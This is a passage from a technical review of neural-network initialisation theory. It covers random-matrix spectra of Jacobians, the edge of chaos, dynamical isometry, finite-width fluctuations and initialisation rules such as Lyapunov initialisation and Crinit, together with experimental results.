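Solving for M in powers of 1/z gives M(z) = 1/z + (L + 1)/z² + …. The mean squared singular value is therefore 1 at every depth, and the variance of the squared singular values is (L + 1) − 1 = L, which agrees with the addition rule for L factors of variance 1.

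The upper edge comes from the same formula. For z beyond the largest eigenvalue, M(z) is positive and falls as z grows. Read backwards, M⁻¹(u) first falls as u increases from zero and then turns upwards, and its lowest point is the edge of the spectrum. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = 1/L, so the largest squared singular value is

(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L,

which is close to e(L + ½) for large L.

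| Depth | Variance of the squares | Largest square | Largest singular value | Share of singular values above 1 | Median singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 39% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 15% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 100 | 273 | 16.5 | 3% | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

The last two columns follow from the closed formula for the density in Pennington and colleagues. The collapse also follows from the fact that determinants multiply. The geometric mean of one layer's singular values is e^(−1/2), or 0.61 (section 2), so the geometric mean for L layers is e^(−L/2), which is 0.0067 at depth 10 and 2 × 10⁻²² at depth 100.

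The network still preserves the length of a typical input, because the few directions it stretches make up for all the others. Dividing the square of the sum of the squared singular values by the sum of their fourth powers gives n/(L + 1), a rough count of the directions that contribute substantially to the output's length. At depth 100, this is about one direction in a hundred. The network also preserves the distance between two random inputs, since their difference is itself a typical vector. But it almost erases any change to the input that lies along the shrunken directions.

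With orthogonal weights and a gain of 1, J is orthogonal, so all its singular values equal 1 at any depth. This fits the depth-independent training times that Saxe and colleagues found (section 1).

### The edge of chaos

An activation function changes the scale of the signal, and it also makes the slopes depend on that scale. In a very wide layer the sums h behave like independent normal numbers with mean zero, so a single number, their variance q, describes them. Approximating a layer by such averages is called mean-field theory. With biases of variance σ_b², the variance evolves from layer to layer as

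q_l = σ_w² E[φ(√q_{l−1} Z)²] + σ_b²,

where Z is a standard normal variable. In many networks q_l settles within a few layers at a fixed point q*. The mean squared singular value of a single factor D_l W_l is then

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* Z)²],

and that of J is χ^L. Small errors in χ add up quickly. Over 100 layers, χ = 0.95 gives 0.006 and χ = 1.05 gives 132.

The same number, χ, determines whether two different inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the network. Let ρ be the correlation between their sums in one layer. The next layer turns ρ into R(ρ), where R is a fixed function with R(1) = 1, and χ is the slope of R at 1. *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks* (Murray, Abrol and Tanner, 2021) describes two phases. In the ordered phase, χ is below 1, the correlation between every pair of inputs tends to 1 with depth, so the network maps them all to the same point, and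 gradients vanish. In the chaotic phase, χ is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart, and gradients explode. The edge of chaos is the set of variances (σ_w², σ_b²) for which χ = 1.

For ReLU, the slope is 1 for half of the sums whatever their variance, so χ = σ_w²/2. The edge is the single point σ_w² = 2, σ_b = 0, which is the He rule. For tanh, the edge is a curve, and q* varies along it. On the edge, correlations still approach 1 with depth l, but the gap shrinks as 1/l² for ReLU and as 1/l for smooth functions such as tanh, instead of exponentially.

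Setting χ = 1 fixes only the average of the squared singular values. The linear Gaussian network in the table has χ = 1, but most of its singular values vanish. An error vector keeps its size on average as it travels backwards through such a network, but the network squeezes it into fewer and fewer directions, which limits how the early layers can change.

### Which activation functions allow isometry

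By the addition rule, each layer on the edge of chaos adds two amounts to the variance, one from the weights and one from the slopes. The weights contribute 1 if they are Gaussian and 0 if they are orthogonal. The slopes contribute the variance of φ′² divided by the square of its mean. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived this formula for any activation function and tabulated several cases. In the table below, p is the share of the sums that fall between −1 and 1. Hard tanh leaves these unchanged and sets the rest to ±1, according to their sign.

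| Activation | σ_w² on the edge of chaos | Variance of the squares, Gaussian | Variance of the squares, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (linear) | 1 | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2L | L |
| hard tanh | 1/p | L/p | L(1 − p)/p |
| modulus, \|h\| | 1 | L | 0 |

Gaussian weights rule out isometry in every row because they contribute 1 per layer whatever the activation function. Pennington and colleagues proved more generally that for activations with slope 1 at the origin, only orthogonal weights allow the spectrum to converge to a stable shape as depth grows.

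ReLU fails even with orthogonal weights, because half of its slopes are zero and half are one. Changing the signal strength does not help, since these proportions stay the same. At least half of the singular values of J are exactly zero, and the largest squared singular value is L^L/(L − 1)^(L−1), or about 270 at depth L = 100. This is the same as the largest value for a linear Gaussian network with one layer fewer.

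With hard tanh, we can adjust p by changing σ_w². As σ_w² falls towards 1 along the edge of chaos, q* falls towards 0, fewer sums reach the flat parts, and p approaches 1. A variance of ¼ at depth 100 requires (1 − p)/p = 0.0025, so only about one sum in 400 can land on a flat part, and the sums need a standard deviation of about 0.33. Keeping the same variance in a deeper network requires weaker signals, with 1 − p shrinking like 1/L.

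When the signal shrinks in this way and the variance stays at a chosen value σ₀² as depth grows, the whole spectrum converges to a limit that depends on the activation function only through the form of its slopes near zero. Pennington and colleagues (2018) found two such limits for common activations, one for functions made of straight pieces, such as hard tanh and a ReLU with its corner at −½ instead of 0, and one for smooth functions, such as the error function and a smoothed ReLU. For σ₀ = ½, the singular values in the smooth case run from 0.57 to 1.56. In the piecewise case, three quarters of them equal 1.13, and the rest are spread between 0 and 0.82. The values at 1.13 come from directions that meet no flat part in any layer, so every layer stretches them by σ_w. Simulated networks of width 1000 and up to 128 layers matched the predictions, although the error function approached its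 limit much more slowly than the others.

An isometric network of this kind starts out almost linear, and its signal is weak. For this reason, Murray and colleagues object to shrinking the bias variance, and small but not tiny values also worked better in their experiments. They proposed widening the linear part of the activation function instead. For odd, bounded functions that are linear between −a and a, they proved that the spread from the slopes and the loss of distance between inputs both go to zero as σ_b²/a² does, so the signal can stay strong if a is large enough.

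The modulus, in the last row of the table, shows why it is risky to rely on the spectrum of J alone. Its slopes are all 1 or −1, so with orthogonal weights every singular value is exactly 1 at any depth. Yet it trains poorly, as Murray and colleagues point out, because the correlations between inputs converge rapidly in the forward pass. J describes only the effect of small changes around one input. The modulus sends x and −x to the same output, which cannot be seen from any derivative at x.

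### The training experiments of 2017

Pennington and colleagues tested whether isometry speeds up training in plain fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 units. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for 100,000 steps of 1000 images each. They averaged over 30 random networks and searched for the best learning rate in each case. All three settings were on the edge of chaos, so the mean squared singular value could not explain any difference between them. The last two columns give the variance of the squared singular values at depth 200 according to the formula above.

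| Activation | σ_w² | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1.05 | about 0.9 | about 201 |
| tanh | 2 | about 100 | about 300 |
| ReLU | 2 | 200 | 400 |

Orthogonal weights should therefore help a great deal in the first setting and little in the other two, and they did. There, the orthogonal networks learned much faster than the Gaussian ones and several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The order of the learning curves was the same for all four optimisers (stochastic gradient descent without momentum, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, RMSProp and Adam). In the first setting, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered much more than the choice of optimiser.

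A second set of runs measured how many steps orthogonal tanh networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy. With q* fixed at 0.025, the number of steps grew like √L and the best learning rate shrank like 1/L. Starting with a small non-zero q*, rather than at exact isometry, gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy. It also preserved the isometry for longer during training.

These results are for very deep plain networks, and the speed comparisons use a low accuracy threshold, given that guessing is right 10% of the time. With 200 layers and 400 units, the networks were also far from the infinite-width limit that the predictions assume. The agreement in ordering is good evidence that the spread of the spectrum matters, but weaker evidence for the formula itself.

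### Mixed results in ordinary networks

Orthogonal weights had given mixed results before this work, and Pennington and colleagues offered an explanation. Most earlier tests used ReLU or similar functions, for which orthogonal weights only halve the variance. The gain is large only near the linear regime. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with the most striking example, in which plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers could be trained from an orthogonal start. Networks with normalisation layers and residual connections, like the language models of section 1, reach large depths without such careful initialisation.

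Huang, Du and Xu (2020) proved in *On the Neural Tangent Kernel of Deep Networks with Orthogonal Initialization* that Gaussian and orthogonal weights lead to the same neural tangent kernel at infinite width. This kernel is a matrix that records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If a network is very wide and the learning rate small, the kernel hardly changes during training and determines its course. In this regime, often called lazy training, orthogonal weights therefore cannot speed up training.

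This is consistent with the different spectra of J. The theorem holds for a fixed number of outputs, so the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the output has only a few rows. In a very wide network, the lengths of these rows depend only on the mean squared singular value, which is the same for both kinds of weights. The rest of the spectrum matters once the network leaves the lazy regime, or when it has about as many outputs as hidden units.

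Their experiments agreed. When the learning rate was small, orthogonal and Gaussian initialisation led to almost the same learning speed, both in a tanh network with 5 layers of 800 units on CIFAR-10 and in a ReLU network with 9 layers of 1600 units on handwritten digits. They then varied the learning rate in the near-linear tanh setting of 2017, with σ_w² = 1.05. At large rates the orthogonal networks learned clearly faster, and the gap widened as the depth went from 50 to 100 to 200 layers. With 100 layers of 400 units, the orthogonal networks also reached better test accuracy. Huang and colleagues summarise a matching theorem by Hu and colleagues for linear networks, which shows that the width gradient descent needs to converge efficiently is independent of depth with orthogonal weights and proportional to depth with Gaussian ones.

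### What has been found since

The early theory assumed that every layer operates at the fixed point q*. This assumption fails at the end of the critical curve, where σ_b = 0 and the signal has no fixed scale above zero. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) showed in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that isometry fails there too, even for orthogonal weights.

The reason is easy to see for the sine activation. With σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0, each layer changes the variance of the sums from q to (1 − e^(−2q))/2, which is about q − q² for small q, so q shrinks like 1/l. The mean squared slope is (1 + e^(−2q))/2, or about 1 − q, which is about 1 − 1/l in layer l. These factors tend to 1, but their product up to depth L falls like 1/L. This product is the mean squared singular value, so doubling the depth halves that value.

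For orthogonal weights, the standard deviation of the squared singular values also falls like 1/L, so the spread relative to the mean stays bounded. For Gaussian weights, the relative spread grows like √L. Combette and colleagues confirmed these rates in individual sine networks with 256 layers of 256 units. The Gaussian prediction became inaccurate once the depth approached the width, while the orthogonal prediction stayed accurate.

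The 2017 experiments avoid this slow decay because they used a small bias variance, which keeps q* above zero. However, this choice also makes the correlations between inputs gradually approach 1. Combette and colleagues proved that the output correlation keeps depending on the input correlation at any depth when σ_b = 0 and the activation's second derivative is zero at the origin, as with sine or tanh. A very deep plain network can preserve either the average gradient or the distinctions between inputs, but apparently not both at unlimited depth.

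They also questioned whether isometry is the right target. In the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the matrix of output correlations, even though J shrinks. The kernel sums contributions from all layers, and the growing number of layers offsets the decay of each gradient. If training speed depends on the kernel, a slowly shrinking Jacobian does little harm.

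*A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network* (2025) gives a rule for sine networks that keeps the largest normalised singular value near 1 at every depth, but the others still spread out, so it stops short of full isometry. Guillen and Gerken (2026), in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived finite-width corrections that level off with depth for tanh networks with orthogonal weights, but not for those with Gaussian weights.

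### The spectrum of hidden features

The Jacobian concerns one input at a time, while a second spectrum describes what a random network does to a whole data set. Let X_l be the n by N matrix whose columns are the outputs of layer l for each of the N data points, divided by √n. The second spectrum is that of the N by N matrix K_l = X_lᵀX_l, which contains the inner products between the features of every pair of data points. This matrix governs how easily a linear output layer can fit the labels.

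If the number of data points N stays fixed while the width grows, K_l converges to a deterministic matrix. In practice N is often comparable to the width or larger, so Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, let both grow in proportion. For one layer of Gaussian weights applied to Gaussian data, they found that the limiting spectrum depends on the activation function only through its mean square and the square of its average slope. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended this to networks of any fixed depth and to non-Gaussian data.

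Their argument goes layer by layer. Scale the activation function so that φ(Z) has mean 0 and variance 1, and let b be the average slope E[φ′(Z)]. Fix the features of layer l − 1. Each row of W_l then gives one unit's sums for all N data points, a normal vector whose covariances are the entries of K_{l−1}. The activation function reduces a small correlation r between two data points to about b²r and leaves the variances at 1. So the covariance matrix of one unit's outputs is approximately

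(1 − b²) I + b² K_{l−1}.

The n units are independent draws with this covariance, and K_l is their average. Averaging a finite number of draws adds noise, which the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. In the limit, K_l has the spectrum of a product of two free matrices, one with the spectrum of the covariance and the other with the Marchenko–Pastur law for the ratio γ = N/n. Starting from the spectrum of the data and repeating this step gives the spectrum at every layer.

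The addition rule for variances applies again. If v_l is the variance of the eigenvalues of K_l, whose mean is 1, then

v_l = γ + b⁴ v_{l−1}.

A linear network has b = 1, so the variance grows by γ in every layer, as it did for the product of Gaussian matrices. For tanh, rescaled to unit variance, b² is about 0.93 and b⁴ about 0.87, and the variance settles at about 7.4γ as depth grows. The activation function thus damps the accumulated noise and the structure of the data at the same rate.

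The extreme case is b = 0, which holds for even functions such as a cosine with its mean subtracted. Every layer then has exactly the Marchenko–Pastur spectrum, whatever the data. Pennington and Worah noticed that such functions leave the spectrum of random Gaussian data unchanged when the layer sizes match, and suggested that they might train better for that reason. When the data has structure, this is a drawback, because the bulk of the spectrum no longer carries any information about the inputs.

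Fan and Wang's theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a smooth activation function and inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Its predictions matched the spectra of random networks on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 images. The ratio γ can be large in practice. With 50,000 data points and a width of 1024, γ is about 49, so at least 48,976 of the 50,000 eigenvalues of K_l are zero. When b = 0, the remaining eigenvalues lie between about 36 and 64, whereas in the infinite-width limit all 50,000 would equal 1.

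## When depth is comparable to width

A network whose depth L grows at fixed width n behaves differently from the infinitely wide networks of section 5. For linear Gaussian layers with weight variance 1/n, the largest singular value of the Jacobian grows like √(eL) in the infinite-width limit, but at any fixed width it eventually shrinks to zero like e^(−L/(2n)). For a real network, the ratio L/n determines which limit is the better description.

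### Each layer multiplies the length by a random factor

Let x be the input of one of these linear layers. The sums h₁, …, h_n are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance |x|²/n, so

|h|² = |x|² · (g₁² + … + g_n²)/n,

where the g's are independent standard normal numbers. The factor on the right has mean 1 and variance 2/n. Its distribution doesn't depend on the direction of x, so the factors of different layers are independent. The logarithm of the squared length is therefore a random walk with one step per layer.

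For a factor 1 + ε with small ε, ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2. The average step is then −1/n, which is minus half the variance of the factor, and the variance of a step is about 2/n. After L layers the logarithm has mean −L/n and variance 2L/n.

In a ReLU network under the He rule, a unit contributes 2g² to the sum if g is positive and nothing otherwise. This contribution has mean 1 and mean square 4 · 3/2 = 6, so its variance is 5. The logarithm now has mean −5L/(2n) and variance 5L/n.

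The table gives the squared length of the signal after L layers, divided by its value at the start. Each range contains this ratio for 90% of random networks.

| Width | Depth | L/n | Linear: median | Linear: range | ReLU: median | ReLU: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 64 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.53 to 1.7 | 0.86 | 0.34 to 2.1 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.12 to 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.021 to 3.9 |
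| 64 | 64 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.036 to 3.8 | 0.082 | 0.0021 to 3.3 |

The networks in the middle row have the same shape as those in the training experiments of 2017. At width 64 and depth 64, two ReLU networks drawn from the same initialiser can easily differ by a factor of a hundred in the squared length of their output.

### The typical network and the average network

The mean over random networks is exactly 1 in every row, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. The medians are lower because a few networks with large outputs raise the mean. For example, if each layer multiplied the squared length by 3/2 or 1/2 with equal probability, the mean would stay at 1. But a typical network would have equal numbers of each factor, so its squared length would fall by a quarter every two layers, reaching 0.056 after 20 layers.

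For a ReLU network with n = L = 64, only 13% of random networks have a squared length above 1, but they account for 87% of the mean. A sample of only a few networks would usually miss them. Estimating the mean to within 10% would take about 15,000 networks, because the variance of the squared length is e⁵ − 1, or about 147.

The He rule preserves the mean, but a single network is likely to be near the median. At small L/n the two are almost equal, so the variance argument of section 1 works well for wide layers.

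### The log-normal theorem

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this picture holds well beyond Gaussian weights. They allow any continuous weight distribution that is symmetric around zero and has finite moments, and they let the layers have different widths n₁, …, n_L. After each layer, a random mask keeps each unit with probability p, and a rescaling restores the mean square. For any fixed input, the logarithm of the normalised squared length is then approximately normal with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

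β = (3/p − 1) · (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L),

plus a correction from the first layer. Linear networks have p = 1 and ReLU networks have p = 1/2, which gives the factors 2 and 5.

The ReLU case needs an argument because the network's weights determine which units are active. Hanin and Nica use the fact that reversing the signs of all the weights into one unit leaves the joint distribution of the weights unchanged but switches that unit between active and inactive. Each unit is therefore active with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the Jacobian has the same singular value distribution as a product with independent masks. So the theorem describes gradients as well as signals.

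The weight distribution matters only through its fourth moment, and only in the first layer, where the input may be concentrated on a few coordinates. The formula for β adds up the reciprocals of the layer widths, so narrower layers contribute more. If a network has 63 layers of width 1024 and one of width 10, the narrow layer contributes more to β than the other 63 combined.

The theorem also shows how the order of limits affects a single input. If n grows with L fixed, β and the logarithm of the normalised length both go to zero. If L grows with n fixed, the logarithm goes to minus infinity. If both grow with L/n fixed, the logarithm stays random and has a normal distribution in the limit.

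Most of the spectrum is less sensitive to the order in which n and L go to infinity. For square Gaussian layers, the distribution of the L-th roots of the singular values of J approaches the density 2λ on the interval from 0 to 1 in either order. The median root is 1/√2, and its hundredth power is about 10⁻¹⁵, the figure in section 5. The order matters for the largest singular values. When L is much greater than n, the second largest is smaller than the largest by a factor of about e^(L/(2n)). In a network ten times as deep as it is wide, that factor is about 150, so one direction of the input almost entirely determines the output.

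### How good the Gaussian approximation is for one unit

At finite width the variance of each sum h is itself random, since it is proportional to the squared length of the previous layer's output. Extreme values then become more common. The standard measure is the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, give it for a ReLU network with one input as

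3[(1 + 5/n)^l − 1]

in layer l. At width 100 this is 0.3 in layer 2 and 1.4 in layer 8. They proved that at a fixed depth the error of the normal approximation shrinks like 1/n, and that adding a correction based on the fourth moments reduces it to order 1/n².

In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) proved for a broad class of weights and activation functions that the normal limit holds if the depth L grows no faster than (log₂ n)^(1/3), where n is the width. Increasing the width from a thousand to a billion raises this bound on depth by only 44%. Celli points out that this restriction is a limitation of the proof. For a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and a single input, the bound on the error is of order L/n, in line with the random walk.

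### Lyapunov initialisation

At a fixed width, the length of the signal after L layers is roughly e^(λL), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The signal vanishes with depth if λ is negative and explodes if it is positive. Kogler and colleagues proved that λ exists for leaky ReLU networks without biases and has the same value in almost every random network. They also proved that the logarithm of the length, minus λL, is approximately normal in deep networks, with a standard deviation proportional to √L.

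For Gaussian weights, this follows from the independence of the steps. For most other distributions, a step depends on the direction of the signal, so the proof must show that the influence of the starting direction dies out. The theorem fails for plain ReLU because all n units of a layer are inactive with probability 2^(−n), which makes the signal zero in every later layer. The probability of this happening at some layer approaches 1 as depth grows. Kogler and colleagues found in simulations that the normal law also fails for tanh.

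With Gaussian weights of standard deviation σ, λ is the average logarithm of the factor by which one layer stretches the signal:

λ = ln σ + ½ E[ln(φ(g₁)² + … + φ(g_n)²)].

The logarithm makes this average awkward, but ln x equals the integral of (e^(−t) − e^(−tx))/t over all positive t. Each unit then contributes one independent factor, and for a leaky ReLU of slope a the result is

λ = ln σ + ∫₀^∞ {e^(−t) − [½(1 + 2t)^(−1/2) + ½(1 + 2a²t)^(−1/2)]ⁿ} / (2t) dt,

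which a computer evaluates easily. Under the He rule and at large width, λ is close to −C/(4n) with C = (5 − 2a² + 5a⁴)/(1 + a²)². For a = 0, C is 5, and doubling λ to describe the squared length recovers the drift of −5/(2n) found above.

The table shows the exact values for slope 0.1. The last column is the standard deviation that makes λ zero.

| Width | λ, He rule | λ, orthogonal with the usual gain | σ, He rule | σ for λ = 0 |
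|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.822 | −0.533 | 0.995 | 2.263 |
| 8 | −0.188 | −0.123 | 0.498 | 0.600 |
| 64 | −0.020 | −0.012 | 0.176 | 0.179 |
| 1024 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Under the He rule, the signal loses more than half its length at each layer at width 2, and 2% at width 64. Lyapunov initialisation, which Kogler and colleagues propose, uses the value in the last column, or the matching gain for orthogonal weights.

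This removes the drift but not the fluctuations. At width 10 and depth 100, the logarithm of the length still has a standard deviation of roughly 3.5, so lengths 30 times larger or smaller than typical are common. A refined version of the rule is therefore to draw a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keep the one whose average output length on the data is closest to 1.

Kogler and colleagues tested the rules on networks with extreme shapes. The first had 100 layers of only 10 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. At this width the exponent under the He rule is about −0.14, which shrinks the signal by a factor of more than a million over the 100 layers. All four new variants (Gaussian or orthogonal weights, with or without candidate selection) clearly beat the Glorot, He and scaled orthogonal rules over 100 runs each. Runs that trained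 usually ended above 85% accuracy, so the new rules helped mainly by making failure less common. Candidate selection helped in the first five epochs (passes through the data) and hurt slightly later.

The second test trained a network with 60 layers of 2 units to fit a polynomial of degree five. After 10,000 steps, in the best 80 of 100 runs, the squared error was 3.18 under the He rule, about the same as for a network that always outputs zero. It was 0.63 with corrected Gaussian weights, 0.60 with uncorrected orthogonal weights, and 0.10 with corrected orthogonal weights and candidate selection. The correction therefore makes a large difference at widths of 2 and 10. There is little reason to use it for a layer with a thousand units, where the corrected and uncorrected scales agree to about 0.1%.

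### The edge of chaos moves at finite width

The Lyapunov exponent of a leaky ReLU network concerns one input. Whether two inputs stay distinguishable depends on the distance between them. In the infinite-width theory of section 5, networks on the edge of chaos, where χ = 1, preserve this distance. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) calculates where that edge lies for a network of width n.

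The method is again a random walk. If two inputs are close together, one layer multiplies their squared distance by σ_w² times the average, over the n units, of φ′(h)²η², where the η's are standard normal numbers. In an infinitely wide layer this product is χ. At finite width, the average has a relative variance of

(3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/n,

which is 2/n for a linear layer and 5/n for ReLU, as before. Half of this variance comes off the average logarithm. For tanh there are two smaller effects. The size of the signal varies from layer to layer, which changes the slopes, and the difference between the inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal itself.

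The logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs drifts by ln χ + a/n per layer, where n is the width and a is negative. On the infinite-width edge for tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, σ_w² is 1.76 and a is −1.68. With these values, a typical network of width 64 shrinks the squared distance by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, so it is in the ordered phase rather than on the edge.

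To preserve the typical distance, ln χ must equal 1.68/n. Increasing the weight variance σ_w² at a fixed bias variance raises χ only slowly, because the stronger signal pushes more sums into the flat parts of tanh. The weight variance therefore has to rise by 7.9/n, which is 0.12 at width 64 and 0.008 at width 1024. Caesar checked this by simulating the walk and finding the σ_w² at which the measured drift changes sign. The simulation agrees with the formula within statistical error at widths of 256 and above. At width 64 the measured shift is 0.14, and Caesar attributes the excess to the next term in the expansion.

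Without biases the shift is much larger, of order 1/√n. The edge then lies at about σ_w² = 1.31 for width 64 and 1.13 for width 256, compared with 1 at infinite width.

Gradients follow the same walk, because J and its transpose have the same singular values and so stretch random vectors by factors with the same distribution, whatever the width or activation function. In simulated tanh networks of width 64 with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar measured the ratio of the squared gradient 96 layers below the output to its value at the output. On the infinite-width edge the median ratio was 0.076 and the mean was 1.6. On the shifted edge the median was 0.83. Gradients of a classification loss on MNIST images gave nearly the same medians.

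Within a single network, the distance between two inputs also changes by different amounts for different pairs. Caesar sent 200 pairs through each of 1000 networks with 200 layers of 64 units, initialised on the infinite-width edge. About 40% of the variance in the log distance was common to all pairs in a network, and the other 60% was specific to the pair. The distance shrank for 93% of pairs.

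### Why earlier calculations disagreed

In earlier simulations, the transition occurred at a larger weight variance for narrower networks, but two earlier analytical expansions found no shift at order 1/n. Caesar attributes the disagreement to two differences between these methods.

The simulations followed single networks, which show the typical distance, whereas the expansions averaged over networks, which gives the mean distance. On the infinite-width edge, the typical distance shrinks while the mean distance grows, because rare networks with large distances dominate the mean. Preserving the mean distance therefore requires a weight variance below the infinite-width value, by an amount of order 1/n, while preserving the typical distance requires a variance above it.

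The expansions also work in powers of L/n at a fixed depth. A drift of c/n per layer multiplies the distance by e^(cL/n) over L layers. To first order this factor is 1 + cL/n, which looks like a harmless correction to a network at an unchanged critical point. The exponential, and the shift in the critical point, become clear only when L is comparable to n.

### Why orthogonal networks are steadier

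An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so a linear network with orthogonal weights has no random walk. In a nonlinear network, only the activation function contributes to the fluctuations. For ReLU, the asymptotic formula of Kogler and colleagues shows the drift of the squared length shrinking from −5/(2n) per layer with Gaussian weights to −3/(2n) with orthogonal weights. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar's theory gives a = −0.51, compared with −1.68 for Gaussian weights, and the measured shift of the edge is about four times smaller. The measured drifts are 13 to 18% weaker than this theory predicts, and Caesar could not explain the discrepancy.

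Guillen and Gerken show how the fluctuations build up with depth. For a single input, let V/n be the covariance between the squared sums h² of two different units in the same layer, to leading order. V starts small, and each layer passes on part of it and adds a new amount:

Gaussian weights add σ_w⁴(E[φ⁴] − E[φ²]²),

orthogonal weights add σ_w⁴(E[φ⁴] − 3E[φ²]²).

The additional −2E[φ²]² term comes from the weak correlations among groups of four entries described in section 2. For a linear layer with signal variance q and σ_w = 1, E[φ⁴] is 3q², so Gaussian weights add 2q² per layer and orthogonal weights add nothing.

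For tanh with σ_w = 1 and no biases, q falls like 1/(2l) in layer l. The recursion for V then gives V/q² ≈ 2l/3 for Gaussian weights and −2 for orthogonal weights at any large depth. A vector of exactly fixed length pointing in a random direction also has V/q² = −2, so the length of the signal in a deep orthogonal tanh network hardly varies from one random draw to the next.

Guillen and Gerken derived similar recursions for the neural tangent kernel, its fluctuations and its first changes in training. These quantities also level off relative to their infinite-width values. In tanh networks with 10 layers of 50 units, the predictions agreed closely with averages over 600 random draws. The result concerns networks at initialisation and in their first training steps, so it gives a mechanism for faster training but does not measure training speed.

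They also proved that a network at the infinite-width critical point stays critical at every fixed order in 1/n. This is compatible with Caesar's shift, since an expansion at fixed order cannot show a moving critical point. Their networks also have no biases, and Caesar's a for orthogonal tanh networks goes to zero as the signal weakens, from −0.86 at a signal variance of 1 to −0.004 at 0.02.

### What happened in training

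Caesar built an initialisation rule, Crinit, from the shifted edge. The edge is a curve, so the rule must also specify a point on it. A larger signal makes a tanh network more nonlinear, but it also makes the correlations between inputs converge faster to a common value. To measure this effect, Caesar sent 128 pairs of inputs, ranging from nearly identical to unrelated, through random networks and tested how well the similarity of each pair's outputs predicted the similarity of its inputs.

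The information stays constant along the edge until the network has compressed the range of similarities by a factor of about e, and then it falls. Crinit uses the largest signal within this limit, which has a variance of 0.31 at depth 32 and 0.14 at depth 96. The constant level is about ½ log₂(1 + 1.2n/L) bits per pair, or 0.6 bits when depth equals width.

The rule then raises σ_w² by the 1/n correction and adjusts the bias variance to match. It also scales the first layer separately so the signal starts at its final size.

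Caesar trained networks with layers of 64 units on MNIST for two epochs, without normalisation layers or residual connections. Each table entry is the mean test accuracy of 100 networks. The learning rate for each rule came from a pilot run with three candidates.

| Activation and weights | Rule | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, Gaussian | σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, Gaussian | infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% |
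| tanh, Gaussian | Crinit | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal | σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| tanh, orthogonal | Crinit | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, Gaussian | He | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| leaky ReLU, Gaussian | Crinit | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The 96-layer result in the last row excludes 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate used there, all 100 networks trained, reaching 91.1%.

Most of Crinit's advantage over the standard rules comes from the choice of signal size and from the first layer. The networks in the infinite-width edge row use both but not the 1/n correction, and at depth 96 their result is within the statistical error of Crinit's. In a larger comparison at depth 32, with a thousand networks per rule, the accuracies were within 0.02 percentage points of each other. Networks with the correction needed 4% fewer steps to reach 85% training accuracy. At width 32 and depth 32,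 where the correction is twice as large, they needed 11% fewer. The theory of the shift is well supported for random networks, but the correction's practical benefit in these runs is small.

Orthogonal weights made a larger difference than the correction. At σ_w² = 1, 10 of the 100 deep tanh networks reached 85% training accuracy with Gaussian weights, and all 100 did with orthogonal weights.

For ReLU, correcting the scale alone did not help. The variance that keeps the typical length constant gave 48.0% at depth 96, against 49.1% for the He rule. The drift is modest at this width, and the greater problem is that a ReLU network maps all inputs to nearly the same direction. The infinite-width formula puts the correlation between two inputs at about 0.995 after 96 layers. In the 10-unit networks of Kogler and colleagues, however, the He rule shrinks the signal by a factor of more than a million,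 and correcting the scale prevents this.

This collapse is faster at finite width. Li, Nica and Roy (2023), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, simulated ReLU networks with 150 layers of 150 units and found that correlations approached 1 sooner than the infinite-width theory predicts. The random fluctuations shrink as the correlation nears 1, so a pair of inputs that happens to become highly correlated tends to stay that way. The remedy is to make the activation function closer to linear in deeper networks. Li and colleagues proved that if the slopes on either side of zero differ from 1 by order 1/√n, where n is the width, the correlations stay random and nontrivial when depth and width grow together. Crinit's leaky ReLU follows the same principle, with a slope of 0.59 for negative inputs at depth 32 and 0.74 at depth 96.

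The evidence is limited to small networks and easy data. Caesar also used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and tuned the scale of the standard rules on it. Crinit beat the best tuned version in eight of twelve comparisons and matched it within the error in the other four. Both tanh rules with Gaussian weights did poorly on networks with 96 layers of 32 units, reaching only 66 to 68% on MNIST. At that depth and width, no non-negative bias variance both preserves the typical distance and keeps the inputs sufficiently distinct.

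### Normalisation layers and residual connections

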